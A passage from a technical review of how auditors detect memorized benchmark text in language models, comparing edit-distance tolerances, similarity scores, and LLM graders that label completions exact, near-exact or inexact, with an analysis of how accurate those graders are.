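| One completion with greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| At least a 0.1% chance of a match when sampling | 1.42% | 2.57% |

With greedy decoding, allowing up to five edits multiplied the extraction rate by about 2.7. On 5,000 Wikipedia passages written after the model's training data ended, the rates stayed close to zero at every tolerance, so the extra matches on the training passages are unlikely to be mostly lucky guesses.

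The table's second row requires more work. When a tester samples completions, many different near-copies could come up, and the chance of getting any of them is the sum of their probabilities:

p_ε = Σ P(v | prefix), over all v in B_ε(s)

A trillion terms are too many to add up, and estimating the sum by sampling can take about 100,000 completions per passage. Cooper and colleagues instead use a search that, at each step, extends 20 partial completions with each of their 40 most probable next tokens and keeps the 20 most probable results. At the last step, it keeps all the results, up to 800. Adding the probabilities of the completions within the tolerance gives a lower bound on the true sum, using about as much compute as sampling 20 completions.

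The search works because the model has few likely alternatives when it completes a memorized passage. For a 50-token completion to have even a 0.1% chance of being generated, its tokens must have a geometric mean probability of about 87%, so it can rarely stray from the model's top choices.

An exact-match rule misses near-copies, as one passage from *The Great Gatsby* shows. Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of reproducing the passage word for word. Including every near-copy that the search found within five edits raises that chance to at least 71.6%. Greedy decoding produced a slightly different version, so a standard test would have recorded no match.

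For Llama 2 70B, a larger model, 1,606 passages from the same book met the 0.1% minimum only when near-copies counted. Of these, 1,289 had no chance of an exact match, which happens when a correct token isn't among the 40 the tester lets the model choose from. Many of the differences were trivial. In one passage, the texts differed in whether a space follows the dash in "money—that", and the chance of a near-copy was 77.7%. Reducing every run of spaces to one wouldn't have fixed this, because one version has no space there. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the model may have trained on several editions of the novel.

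Auditors can't correct exact counts with a fixed multiplier because the gap between exact and looser counts varies too much. On *Gatsby*, the number of passages that only the looser rule found grew from 76 for the 7B version of Llama 2 to 1,606 for the 70B version, and the typical share of probability on the exact text fell. For OLMo 2 on Wikipedia, that share rose slightly in larger models.

A loose rule can have an even larger effect on short texts. Anand gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and found exact matches on 8.8% of problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and ROUGE-L matches on 22.6%. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the rates were 2.2% and 8.0%. Unlike most of the *Gatsby* matches, many of these matches cover only a few words, which a model could have predicted.

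A higher tolerance also makes it harder to find suitable controls. Cooper and colleagues' *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* counts a text as unseen only if the training data contains nothing within the chosen tolerance of it. An auditor who accepts up to five edits in a completion must therefore also rule out training texts within five edits of a control.

### When a score is enough

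Similarity scores take little computation, and anyone with the same texts and software can reproduce them. The beam search returns up to eight million candidate completions for 10,000 passages. A computer can calculate an edit distance for each one, but having a language model grade them all would be very expensive. Auditors who keep the scores can also change the threshold later without running the model again.

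Other auditors need to know a score's settings to repeat it exactly, though, and a report that gives only "ROUGE-L, 0.75" leaves them out. Some ROUGE software can reduce words to their stems, so that "landings" matches "landing" and "lasts" matches "last". With stemming on, the Normandy pair shares eight tokens and its score rises from 0.57 to 0.76, just above the usual threshold. The passage about Jupiter's moon scores about 0.63 if the completion's two extra sentences count, and 1.00 if the auditor cuts the completion to the length of the remainder, as Anand does. The same cut lowers the Hotmail pair's score to about 0.4, because it removes "to 250MB".

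Similarity scores can also miss a match when the model changes the format. Xu and colleagues tested Aquila2-34B, whose training data had accidentally included the entire test set of GSM8K, a collection of school math problems. The dataset marks the final answer with "####", but the model consistently wrote "The answer is" instead. The two texts share no words at those points, so no overlap score with a reasonable threshold could have found a match there. A person comparing a few examples would soon have noticed the pattern.

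For long remainders, a small edit distance is probably enough for an auditor, since a near-copy of 50 tokens is hard to attribute to chance, whichever tokens differ. Reporting the match rate at several tolerances, as the beam-search study does, also shows readers how much the result depends on the tolerance chosen. Short remainders are harder to grade because a single word can determine whether two sentences agree. Golchin and Surdeanu concluded that neither ROUGE-L nor BLEURT could identify near-exact matches, and had GPT-4 read and grade each pair.

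## Using a language model to label completions

Similarity scores don't show whether a changed word matters, so some auditors use a language model to compare the two texts instead. Golchin and Surdeanu introduced this practice and the labels exact, near-exact and inexact in a paper written in 2023 and published at a machine learning conference in 2024.

One of their two methods uses no labels. For each partition, the audited model completes ten items twice, once under an instruction that names the dataset and once under an instruction that doesn't. The auditor then compares the average ROUGE-L or BLEURT scores. This method needs no score threshold because it uses only the difference between the two averages. But an average can rise even when no completion is a copy. On the training split of XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, naming the dataset raised GPT-4's average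 ROUGE-L from 0.18 to 0.38, a statistically significant increase. Human experts read the ten completions and found no exact match and at most one near-exact match.

Golchin and Surdeanu therefore wanted to judge each completion as the experts did. Their second method gives GPT-4 a few pairs the experts had already labelled and has it grade the rest.

### What the labels mean

The experts' definition requires a near-exact match to "show considerable overlap and maintain significant semantic and structural similarity" to the original without being identical to it. The definition sets no minimum for how much wording, meaning or structure a completion must share with the remainder. The 2023 paper doesn't define an inexact match, so the label covers any completion that is neither exact nor near-exact.

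The two experts agreed almost perfectly. Golchin and Surdeanu attribute this to the small sample and to how obvious contamination is when it occurs. Their explanation is plausible for long passages, but their short examples are harder to judge.

A test on GSM8K, a collection of school math problems, shows why the near-exact label is needed. OpenAI had disclosed that GPT-4's training data included material from the dataset's training split. Golchin and Surdeanu gave GPT-4 the opening of a problem about John, who writes 20 pages a day. The opening broke off while asking how long he would need "to write 3", and GPT-4 continued "books of 400 pages each?" The dataset has "books that are 400 pages each?" An exact-match rule rejects this completion, and so does a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.75, since the pair scores 0.73. The experts and the grader both called it near-exact. The wording is easy to guess,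 but nothing in the opening suggests the number 400.

### The prompt, part by part

The grading prompt has six parts:

1. It introduces a reference text (the remainder) and a candidate text (the completion), and describes the candidate as "a generated replica" of the reference.
2. It sets the task, which is to decide whether the candidate is an exact or near-exact match.
3. It adds that near-exact candidates "must precisely match" the reference in sentence structure, overlap and "contextual similarity", a term that it doesn't explain.
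4. It tells GPT-4 to respond only with "Yes" or "No".
5. It gives four worked examples with their answers. The sentence about the cat is the exact match, and the passages about Ganymede, the Normandy anniversary and Hotmail are the near-exact ones.
6. It ends with the new pair to grade.

Golchin and Surdeanu illustrate the last part with a pair that describes Mount Olympus as "in the center of the earth" in the reference and "located at the center of the earth" in the candidate. The answer for this pair is "Yes (near-exact match)".

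GPT-4 doesn't receive the prefix, the name of the dataset or the name of the audited model. This suits the task, which is only to compare two texts, because a guess about memorization can't affect the label. But GPT-4 also has no way to identify which words of a completion repeat the prefix.

Golchin and colleagues reused the same prompt in their 2024 follow-up and limited GPT-4's answers to ten tokens. Ten tokens are enough for "Yes (near-exact match)" but too few for GPT-4 to work through a difficult pair before it answers.

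### Where the instructions and examples conflict

The prompt asks for only "Yes" or "No", but each worked example also names the kind of match in brackets. The auditor needs to know the kind because one exact match is enough to call a partition contaminated, while it takes two near-exact matches. If GPT-4 answered only "Yes", the auditor couldn't tell which rule applied. The Mount Olympus answer suggests that GPT-4 followed the examples rather than the instruction.

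An auditor can avoid this problem by finding exact matches with a program, which is cheaper and more reliable than a grader. The grader then only has to decide whether each remaining completion is near-exact or inexact. The prompt gives it little help with this decision, because it includes three examples of near-exact matches but none with the answer "No". Golchin and Surdeanu say that the examples help GPT-4 tell near-exact matches from inexact ones, but the examples don't show how much change is too much.

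The phrase "precisely match" is also much stricter than the examples, which allow fairly free rewriting. In the Hotmail pair, the reference is a sentence about Hotmail, but the candidate is a sentence about Microsoft that mentions Hotmail near the end. The Ganymede candidate adds two sentences. A person who followed the instruction strictly would reject both. The experts worked from the looser wording of the definition ("considerable", "significant"), so they and the grader used different written standards.

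These features probably have opposing effects. The lack of a negative example should make GPT-4 more likely to answer "Yes", and so should the word "replica", which implies that the candidate is a copy before GPT-4 has compared anything. "Precisely" should make a "Yes" less likely. These effects are inferred from the prompt's wording. Neither study reports grading the same pairs with a revised prompt, so their results don't show which effect is stronger.

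Golchin and Surdeanu could have used better examples. They had already classed "The dog waited at the top" as inexact, and it differs by one word from the cat sentence at the start of their list of examples. Including it with the answer "No (inexact match)" would have shown GPT-4 that a single word can change the label.

### Completions that fall between the labels

The first study didn't define an inexact match. In the follow-up study, Golchin and colleagues describe it as a completion that "differs entirely" from the original. Taken literally, this definition leaves some completions without a label. For example, a completion that copies half of the remainder and then diverges is too different to be near-exact, but it doesn't differ entirely.

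The first study's examples include such completions. One is for an item from AG News, a dataset of short news items sorted by topic. The item begins with soaring oil prices and worries about the economy, and continues "and the outlook for earnings are expected to hang over the stock market". When the prompt gave the wrong topic, GPT-4 wrote "and the outlook for the dollar pressured stocks on Friday". The first four words match, but almost nothing after them does. Golchin and Surdeanu class the completion as inexact, which seems right, though it clearly overlaps with the original.

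Another AG News item, about a new contract for the American football player Chad Pennington, is harder to label. The remainder is "quarterback the highest-paid player in franchise history". GPT-3.5 wrote "28-year-old signal caller the highest-paid player in franchise history" and added three more sentences. Golchin and Surdeanu class this as inexact, even though it reproduces six of the remainder's seven words in order. They class the Ganymede candidate as near-exact, although it also runs well past the end of its reference. The paper doesn't explain why the labels differ. Perhaps it is because GPT-3.5 changed a word as well as adding text, or because it added much more.

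A third case has no published label. Without the dataset's name in the instruction, GPT-4 completed the Nicolas Cage item as "Nicolas Cage's new son and Superman share the same name, Kal-el." Its ROUGE-L against the original is 0.57, the same as for the Normandy pair, which the experts accepted. But many readers would probably reject this completion because it adds a comparison with Superman and restructures the sentence around that comparison.

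The label affects the follow-up study's conclusions. Golchin and colleagues treat items with exact and near-exact matches as memorized and all others as not memorized, then compare GPT-4's performance on the two groups. An item whose completion is a partial copy is therefore counted as not memorized, as is an item whose completion has nothing in common with the original.

Defining an inexact match as anything that is neither exact nor near-exact gives every completion a label, but it makes the inexact label very broad. An auditor who wants to keep partial copies separate can record the longest shared run of words next to each label.

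Some invented completions of the lighthouse sentence show where graders are likely to disagree. The original is "Its first keeper, a retired schoolteacher, logged every passing ship in green ink."

| Completion | Difficulty | Suggested label |
|---|---|---|
| "In green ink, its first keeper, a retired schoolteacher, logged every passing ship." | Every word is there, but a phrase has moved | Near-exact |
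| "Its first keeper, a retired schoolteacher, logged every passing ship in blue ink." | One detail is wrong | Near-exact |
| "Its first keeper, a retired schoolteacher, never logged a passing ship in green ink." | The wording is close, but the meaning is the opposite | Inexact |
| "Its first keeper, a retired schoolteacher, logged every storm in a leather notebook." | The first eight words match, then the text diverges | Inexact |
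| "A former teacher was the first to tend the light, and he noted each vessel in green." | The meaning is close, but the wording is new | Inexact |
| "Visitors can still read the keeper's logbook, which he wrote in green ink." | Only one unusual detail survives | Inexact |

The second row is debatable. The wrong colour might make the completion inexact, as the error in the dog sentence does, but the keeper's ink is one detail among several, whereas the dog sentence gets wrong the only thing it had to supply. The third and last rows are worth a second look for memorization, since a model would be unlikely to produce green ink by chance.

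Most importantly, the auditor should settle such cases before grading begins. The auditor could also add labeled pairs like these to the prompt as negative examples, which the original prompt lacks.

### Asking whether two texts mean the same

Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, had GPT-4o grade completions only on meaning. They trained two small open models on translations of three English multiple-choice benchmarks, which in most cases raised the models' scores on the English originals. To find out whether a completion test would detect this training, they hid one answer option in each English question and had the model supply it. GPT-4o then decided whether the supplied option meant the same as the hidden one.

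GPT-4o had to answer "true" or "false", and the prompt gives one example of each. The false example compares "The sky is blue" with "The sky is clear". These sentences have the same structure and share three of their four words, so shared wording isn't enough for a "true". It isn't necessary either, because the question is only about meaning. GPT-4o should therefore accept the lighthouse paraphrase about the former teacher, which is inexact under the three-label scheme.

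Ignoring the wording is reasonable for a short answer option, since a model may output a memorized option in different words. But as with BLEURT, a match in meaning alone is weak evidence of memorization.

The grader found few matches. LLaMA3-8B, one of the two models, supplied 8.2% of the hidden options on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, before Yao and colleagues gave it extra training. After they trained it on the English test itself, it supplied only 4.8%, although it then answered 98% of the questions correctly. The grader was asked about meaning, which is more forgiving than asking about wording, so strict grading can't explain the low figure. The heavy extra training may have made the model worse at following the instruction to fill in a missing option, although the study doesn't test this. When the researchers instead gave the model part of a question with its options and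 checked whether it predicted the next few tokens correctly, its score rose from 10% before the extra training to 73% after. The model had memorized the text, but the prompt used for the graded answers did not elicit it.

### Searching training data for rephrased questions

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, used a grader on training data instead of completions. They had found that training Llama 2 13B on a paraphrased copy of MMLU raised its score on the original from 54.8% to 85.9%, and that a search for shared word sequences didn't flag the paraphrases.

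The LLM decontaminator works in two steps. It first converts every test item and training item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's content, and finds the few training items closest to each test item. A strong language model such as GPT-4 then labels each pair "True" if the training item might be a rephrased version of the test item, or "False" if not. The first step limits the number of pairs because running a language model on every possible pair in a large dataset would be too expensive.

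Yang and colleagues compared the tool with simpler methods on three MMLU subjects. Each comparison used 100 pairs of questions that were rephrasings of each other and 100 random pairs. They report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged pairs that are rephrasings) and recall (the share of rephrasings that the method flags) using the same formula as ROUGE-L's F-score.

| Subject and language of the rephrased questions | Ten-gram overlap | Multi-QA embeddings | Multilingual embeddings | LLM decontaminator |
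|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, English | 0 | 0.985 | 0.934 | 0.960 |
| Algebra, Chinese | 0 | 0.179 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Sociology, English | 0 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.940 |
| Sociology, Chinese | 0 | 0.020 | 1 | 0.950 |
| US history, English | 0 | 0.805 | 0.111 | 0.970 |
| US history, Chinese | 0 | 0 | 0.985 | 0.980 |

The zeros for ten-gram overlap, which looks for shared sequences of ten tokens, are less informative than they look, because the rephrasing procedure checked each new version with a detector such as n-gram overlap and tried again if the detector caught it. Such a detector was therefore bound to do badly on the versions that remained.

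The comparison with embeddings is fairer, and the result is closer than the researchers suggest. In four of the table's six rows, at least one of the embedding methods scores higher than the tool, although a blog post by Yang, Chiang and colleagues says that the tool is more robust "in all cases with the highest f1 scores". The tool's advantage is consistency. Its score never falls below 0.94, while each embedding method fails almost completely in at least one row. On rephrased programming problems, the tool scored between 0.974 and 0.995 and beat both embedding methods in every case.

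Embeddings also need a similarity threshold, and Yang and colleagues show that the right one varies by subject. A threshold that works for algebra misses rephrased sociology questions, and lowering it enough to catch them flags many unrelated algebra questions. The grader needs no threshold because it makes a separate decision about each pair.

Even so, the scores probably overstate the grader's accuracy. Random pairs of questions are usually easy to tell apart, even within one subject. In real use, the grader reads only the closest training items the first step finds, so the pairs it must reject are much more alike. The grader can also miss rephrasings. Yang and colleagues report that only their tool avoided false positives. With perfect precision, an F1 of 0.94 means it missed about 11 of the 100 rephrased sociology questions.

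The tool found that CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises that an OpenAI model wrote, contained rephrased versions of 21 of the 164 problems in the HumanEval programming benchmark. It also found that the training split of MATH, a collection of competition problems, contained rephrased versions of 79 problems from the test split. For example, the question of how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11 is in the test split, and the question of how many positive three-digit numbers are divisible by 11 is in the training split.

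This grader also has borderline cases. A GSM8K test problem gives Emil's age, says that at 24 he will be half as old as his father and twice as old as his brother, and asks for the sum of their present ages. A training problem asks the same about Diane, who will be 30. The reasoning is identical, but the names, numbers and answers differ. Yang and colleagues leave open whether this counts as contamination. A same-meaning grader should output "false", and a grader of near-exact matches should probably output "No". A developer worried about inflated scores might still want to remove the training problem.

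An auditor who borrowed the "rephrased" question for a completion test would catch more altered copies, including translations, but the matches would again be weaker evidence of memorization.

### Asking whether the text is predictable

A grader can also help assess memorization by judging how predictable a text is. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, to grade passages that a model still completed word for word after they were removed from its training data. The researchers asked Gemini whether each completion was a simple pattern that a model could produce "without requiring memorization".

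The prompt has four examples for each answer, which makes it better balanced than the one for near-exact matches. The "No" examples are well-known texts, including a Bible verse and a passage from the US Wilderness Act. The "Yes" examples are an alphabet in a website menu, a list of US states in alphabetical order, a lettered index of medical abbreviations and a long row of # signs.

Gemini also receives the prefix, which it needs because a pattern usually starts there, and the completions of three different models, with a note on whether they agree. In the examples, agreement alone doesn't determine the answer. All three models gave the same continuation of a popular internet text with scrambled letters, but the answer is "No", presumably because all of them could have memorized such a widely copied text. The answer for the list of states is "Yes", even though one model made a mistake in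 it.

The researchers used Gemini's answers alongside two other measures, both based on whether a model trained on different data produced the same completion. They caution that none of the three perfectly separates memorization from generalization. All four "Yes" cases among Gemini's examples are lists or repetitions, so it is unclear whether Gemini would recognize a stock phrase such as "but donations are welcome" as equally predictable.

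Simple rules can do part of this work without a grader. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) classes a passage as a template if it only repeats a short sequence of tokens, such as "Go Go Go", or consists of numbers counting upward between fixed separators. For repetition with small variations, it measures how far a passage shrinks under Huffman coding, a compression method that gives the shortest codes to the most frequent symbols. These rules take almost no compute and always give the same answer, but they are narrow. The counting rule applies only to numbers, so it would miss the alphabetical list of states.

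After matching, an auditor could apply either approach to only the matches. Each matching completion would then have one label for how closely it follows the original and another for how predictable the original was, and a mistake in one label would not change the other.

### A judge without a fixed remainder

The judge model in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified graded whole conversations for task-specific detail, so the audit did not need to split each task into a prefix and a remainder. Grading for detail can catch memorized information that a near-exact rule would miss, such as an unusual function name in an otherwise original answer. However, the model asking the questions may accidentally reveal details, so the judge has to work out which ones the audited model supplied itself, a problem that a completion test avoids.

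Such details are especially useful on this benchmark because many of its tests are faulty. OpenAI reviewed 27.6% of the tasks, concentrating on ones that models frequently got wrong. At least 59.4% of the reviewed tasks had tests that reject working code. A model that has memorized the reference solution may pass these tests even when they reject a different, correct solution.

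## How often the grader is wrong

The accuracy usually quoted for a grader of completions is 92 to 100%, from Golchin and Surdeanu. That is how often GPT-4 and two human experts reached the same verdict on a whole partition, which is easier than labelling each completion correctly.

### What the 92 to 100% measures

Golchin and Surdeanu audited GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same 14 partitions from seven datasets. GPT-4 and the experts each graded ten completions per model and partition, then judged a partition contaminated if it had one exact or two near-exact matches. The grader agreed with the experts on all 14 partitions for GPT-4 and on 13 of 14 for GPT-3.5.

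| Audited model | Contaminated, according to the experts | Of these, found by the grader | Clean, according to the experts | Of these, wrongly flagged by the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Both | 8 | 7 | 20 | 0 |

The 28 verdicts are based on 280 completions, but the study doesn't report how many of the 280 labels agreed. A verdict can be right even when several labels are wrong. If a partition has one clear exact match, the grader can mislabel the other nine completions without changing the result.

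The experts' verdicts are also opinions about the completions and don't show what was in the training data, so the study would count a lucky guess as a success if it was graded correctly.

Fourteen verdicts are too few to show that the grader is highly accurate. A grader that is right 77% of the time would have about a 2.5% chance of getting all 14 right, so the exact 95% confidence interval for a perfect score starts at 77%. For 13 correct verdicts out of 14, the interval runs from 66% to 99.8%. Both intervals assume that the verdicts are independent, which they may not be, because most of the datasets supply two closely related partitions.

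The GPT-3.5 result is almost no evidence of the grader's skill. The grader called every partition clean, and a program that always did so would also have scored 13 of 14. An older method, which asks a chatbot to recite the first items of a dataset, got 13 of 14 in the same way when Golchin and Surdeanu scored it leniently. For GPT-4, calling every partition clean would have scored only 7 of 14, so the grader's perfect score is evidence that it can tell contaminated partitions from clean ones.

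Across both models, the grader found seven of the eight contaminated partitions, a sensitivity of 87.5% (exact 95% interval 47% to 99.7%). It raised no false alarms on 20 clean partitions, so its specificity on partitions is probably above 83%. Its specificity on single completions could be lower. If a grader mislabeled one in 20 inexact completions as near-exact, and its errors were independent, it would still have about a one-in-six chance of raising no false alarms on 20 clean partitions that contained only inexact completions.

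The reason for using a grader is to find near-exact matches, since a program can find exact ones. But only three of these verdicts depended on near-exact matches. In the other five of the eight contaminated partitions, the experts had found an exact match. The grader got two of the three right. It got the verdict wrong for GPT-3.5's completions on the test split of XSum, where the experts found at least two near-exact matches and the grader found at most one.

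The worked examples in the grading prompt weren't fully separate from the test either. The sentence about the cat comes from the WNLI validation split, one of the 14 partitions.

### Correcting for chance

The GPT-3.5 result shows why percent agreement can mislead. When one label is much more common than the others, a grader can agree with people most of the time by always choosing it. Chance-corrected statistics remove the agreement that two raters would reach if each assigned labels at random, at their usual rates:

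corrected agreement = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two common versions calculate Pₑ differently. Cohen's kappa uses how often each rater gives each label, while Scott's pi uses the average of the two raters' rates.

For GPT-3.5, the experts called 1 of 14 partitions contaminated and the grader called none. They agreed on 13 of 14 partitions (93%), which is also the agreement expected by chance (1/14 × 0 + 13/14 × 1 = 13/14), so Cohen's kappa is 0. Scott's pi is slightly negative. Over all 28 verdicts, kappa and pi are both 0.91. With only one contaminated partition to test the grader on, the kappa of 0 doesn't prove that it is useless on GPT-3.5's completions.

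*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) shows the same problem in a larger experiment. Nine language models answered 400 trivia questions, and other models judged whether each answer matched the reference answers. This task is easy for people. Three human judges agreed with their majority vote 98.5% of the time on average, with a Scott's pi of 0.96.

Llama-3 8B, one of the smaller judges, agreed with people well over 80% of the time, but its pi was 0.59. The best judges, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B, had a pi of 0.87 or 0.88. Some judges with more than 90% agreement still gave a model a total score more than ten points away from the human score. For judges with a pi above 0.8, the difference was at most about five points.

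Low agreement matters less if an auditor only wants to rank models. A simple program that accepted any answer containing a reference answer had a pi of just 0.64, but it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, because it made similar errors on all of them.

A chance-corrected agreement score is still a single number, so an auditor also needs the counts for each label. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 3.5 judge whether an AI agent's stored memories had made its response unsafe. The judge agreed with a human annotator on about 91% of 855 cases and missed none of the cases the annotator labeled positive. But it flagged 161 cases, and the annotator confirmed only 81. Agreement was high even though about half of the judge's positive labels were wrong, because positives were rare. Cohen's kappa for these counts is 0.62.

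### What a 5% correction can hide

Golchin and colleagues reused the GPT-4 grader in 2024 and had people review its labels. The reviewers changed 5% of them, all in borderline cases between near-exact and inexact. This is better evidence than the partition verdicts because it concerns single completions and covers many more of them. The study design has four datasets of 200 items each, three kinds of prompt and five settings for the number of examples in the prompt, which gives 12,000 completions. If people reviewed them all, they changed about 600 labels.

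Golchin and colleagues consider this consistent with the earlier 92 to 100%, but one figure counts completions and the other counts partitions.

A 5% error rate sounds low, but the errors all affect the near-exact class, which may be small. The study shows the size of that class only in a plot and doesn't say how many labels changed in each direction. Invented counts for 1,000 completions show what could happen:

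| Grader's label | Completions | Changes by reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 300 | None |
| Near-exact | 100 | 35 become inexact |
| Inexact | 600 | 15 become near-exact |

The reviewers changed 50 labels, or 5% of the total, but 35% of the grader's near-exact labels were wrong. Including the exact matches lowers the overall error rate, although they don't test the grader's judgement. The grader found 65 of the 80 matches that were labelled near-exact after the review, or 81%.

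The reviewers may also have changed too few labels. Golchin and colleagues describe the review as an extra layer on top of GPT-4's labels and don't mention hiding those labels. A reviewer who knows that GPT-4 chose "near-exact" needs a reason to overrule it, and there is seldom a clear one for a borderline pair. The reviewers would probably have disagreed with GPT-4 more than 5% of the time if they had graded the completions themselves.

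In *EvalMem* (2026), which tests the long-term memory of AI systems, two trained annotators labelled each sampled answer without seeing the grader's label, and a third settled their disagreements. The annotators practised on 30 examples that didn't count towards the result. An auditor could measure the effect of showing reviewers the grader's label by hiding it for a random half of the answers and comparing how often reviewers disagree with the grader in each half.

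### Results from similar tasks

These two studies seem to be the only published tests of a grader on exact, near-exact and inexact completions, and both used a GPT-4 model from June 2023. Newer results come from related tasks, in which a model checks an answer against a reference or a set of criteria.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) is the closest in subject. It used GPT-4.1 to label memorization in a test of scientific discovery, and five experts labelled 135 of the same items. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test of obscure knowledge, used GPT-5.6-Sol, a much newer model, to sort answers into three classes. *A-TMA* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, used Llama 3.3 70B to label answers correct, partially correct or incorrect, and a person checked 100 of them without seeing the model's labels.

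| Study | Labels | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | Memorization | 89% | 0.77 |
| *Blind Men and the Elephant* | Three classes | 90–93% | 0.82–0.88 |
| *A-TMA* | Correct, partial, incorrect | 80% | 0.70 |
| *A-TMA* | Acceptable, incorrect | 93% | 0.85 |
| *EvalMem* | Correct, wrong | 97% | 0.91 |

The two rows for *A-TMA* cover the same 100 answers. Merging "correct" and "partially correct" raised agreement from 80% to 93%, so most of the disagreement was about whether an answer was fully or only partially correct. These answers typically named the right thing but left out a required detail.

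A grader can also misapply a middle label because it understands the label differently from the people who defined it. *Fortunate Recall* (2026), another study of AI memory, had six models regrade 100 verdicts by its main judge. A majority of the six agreed with 74 of the judge's 76 "correct", "wrong" and "abstain" verdicts but disagreed with 19 of its 24 "partial" verdicts. The judge had been using "partial" for incomplete answers, although the instructions reserved it for a different fault. The six models aren't a human standard, but a consistent difference like this is easy to correct by rewriting the definition.

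"Near-exact" is also a middle label, and it is loosely defined, so a modern grader's error rate is likely to be highest there. As a rough estimate from these studies, a good grader might agree with people on about 90% of labels when there are three to choose from, but agreement on the middle label could be much lower.

How often people agree with each other limits how well any grader can score. In the study of scientific laws, pairs of experts agreed on memorization with kappas between 0.62 and 0.88, so the grader's 0.77 was about what another expert would get. If two careful people often disagree about which completions are near-exact, the definition needs revising before anyone can measure a grader's errors.

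### Small differences that change the meaning

Similarity scores barely register a changed number, name or "not", so catching such changes is one of the main reasons to use a grader.

Graders seem to catch wrong names well. Thakur and colleagues classified the mistakes in a sample of 900 trivia answers and checked how often two of the best judges rejected each kind. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing. But it rejected only 33.9% of the answers that were too vague, and Llama-3 70B rejected 23.3%. A vague answer might list Tudor monarchs as "Edward" and "Mary" instead of "Edward VI" and "Mary I". In a completion test, the equivalent error would be accepting a completion that left out a date or a qualification.

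Errors also become harder to track in longer answers. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) inserted increasing numbers of factual errors into answers of 250 to 700 characters and measured whether the judges' scores fell as errors were added. The measure was Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that would be −1 if every increase in errors lowered the score. Llama 3.3 70B, judging with a reference answer, reached −0.86. A smaller language model combined with an entailment model, which is trained to decide whether one text follows from another, reached −0.96. An auditor worried about reversed meanings could add such an entailment check.

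Two recent benchmarks offer ways to make test cases. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) changes one important claim in an answer, for example by turning a 48% rise in basketball attendance into a 35% rise, swapping names or adding a negation. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses simple programs to alter numbers, remove names, cut off the end of a text or repeat sentences. An auditor could make the same edits to exact copies of real remainders, decide the correct label for each and check whether the grader agrees.

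### Leniency towards paraphrase

Graders also tend to accept too much, though the evidence is mixed. Thakur and colleagues estimated leniency by assuming that a judge gives the right verdict with some probability and otherwise guesses. When guessing, GPT-4 Turbo would mark an answer correct 69% of the time and Llama-3 70B 90% of the time. But the best judges in the same study made more false negatives than false positives. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, GPT-5.6-Sol was slightly more generous than the human annotators, giving full marks to 40.7% of answers on average, compared with their 39.2%.

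Smaller models can score much more generously. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two of them with nine human annotators on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, Llama-3 8B scored answers 23 points higher than the annotators did, and Qwen2.5 7B scored them 10 points higher, even though both models nearly always gave the same score when they graded an answer again.

Paraphrase is a special problem for completion tests. Most graders have to accept a correct answer in any wording, and their developers test them for this. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), for example, rewords an answer and checks that the judge gives it the same score. But freely rewording a near-exact match should often change its label, because the wording is the evidence of memorization. A model that does well on ordinary grading tests may therefore be too lenient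 with paraphrases, and an auditor can't reuse those tests without changing the expected grades.

Some models also give answers outside the two labels allowed. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) included 50 pairs of short statements that judges had to label similar or not similar. GPT-4o-mini and two open models sometimes answered "somewhat_similar", which wasn't an option. In a completion test, a program that looks for "near-exact" or "inexact" might discard such answers or assign them to the wrong class, even though they probably concern the borderline pairs that people should read.

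### Errors unrelated to the match

A grader can make mistakes even when the comparison is easy. Thakur and colleagues gave judge models answers that copied a reference answer word for word, and many of the models marked some of these answers wrong. This is another reason to find exact matches with a program.

Layout can also affect the label. Dev and colleagues changed only the blank lines, spaces or indentation in answers and checked whether four judges' verdicts stayed the same. On two of the three benchmarks where they tried this, the judges' lowest average scores came from these layout tests, below those for rewording. They used only about ten answers per benchmark, so the exact rates are unreliable. An auditor can easily avoid the problem by normalizing the spacing of both texts before grading, except in code where spacing matters.

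A grader's own knowledge can also cause errors. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade against the reference they were given. The judges often rejected answers that matched the wrong reference, which should have counted as correct. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the researchers drew the wrong references at random from other questions.

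Lee and colleagues' results for newer models suggest that this is not a fundamental limitation of such judges, although they call it one. GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points. A version of Qwen-3 30B that reasons before it answers lost 13.8 points on the science questions, while the ordinary version lost 49.3. Prompting a judge to reason step by step didn't solve the problem.

This could matter in a completion test because datasets contain mistakes. If a remainder gives the wrong year for a battle and the audited model copies the mistake, the match is especially good evidence of memorization, but a grader biased toward the correct year might reject it. The risk is probably smaller than in Lee and colleagues' experiment, because a completion grader has no question to answer. GPT-4 accepted the pair that puts Mount Olympus "in the center of the earth", although both sentences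 are false.

Three further risks seem to have no published measurement for this task:

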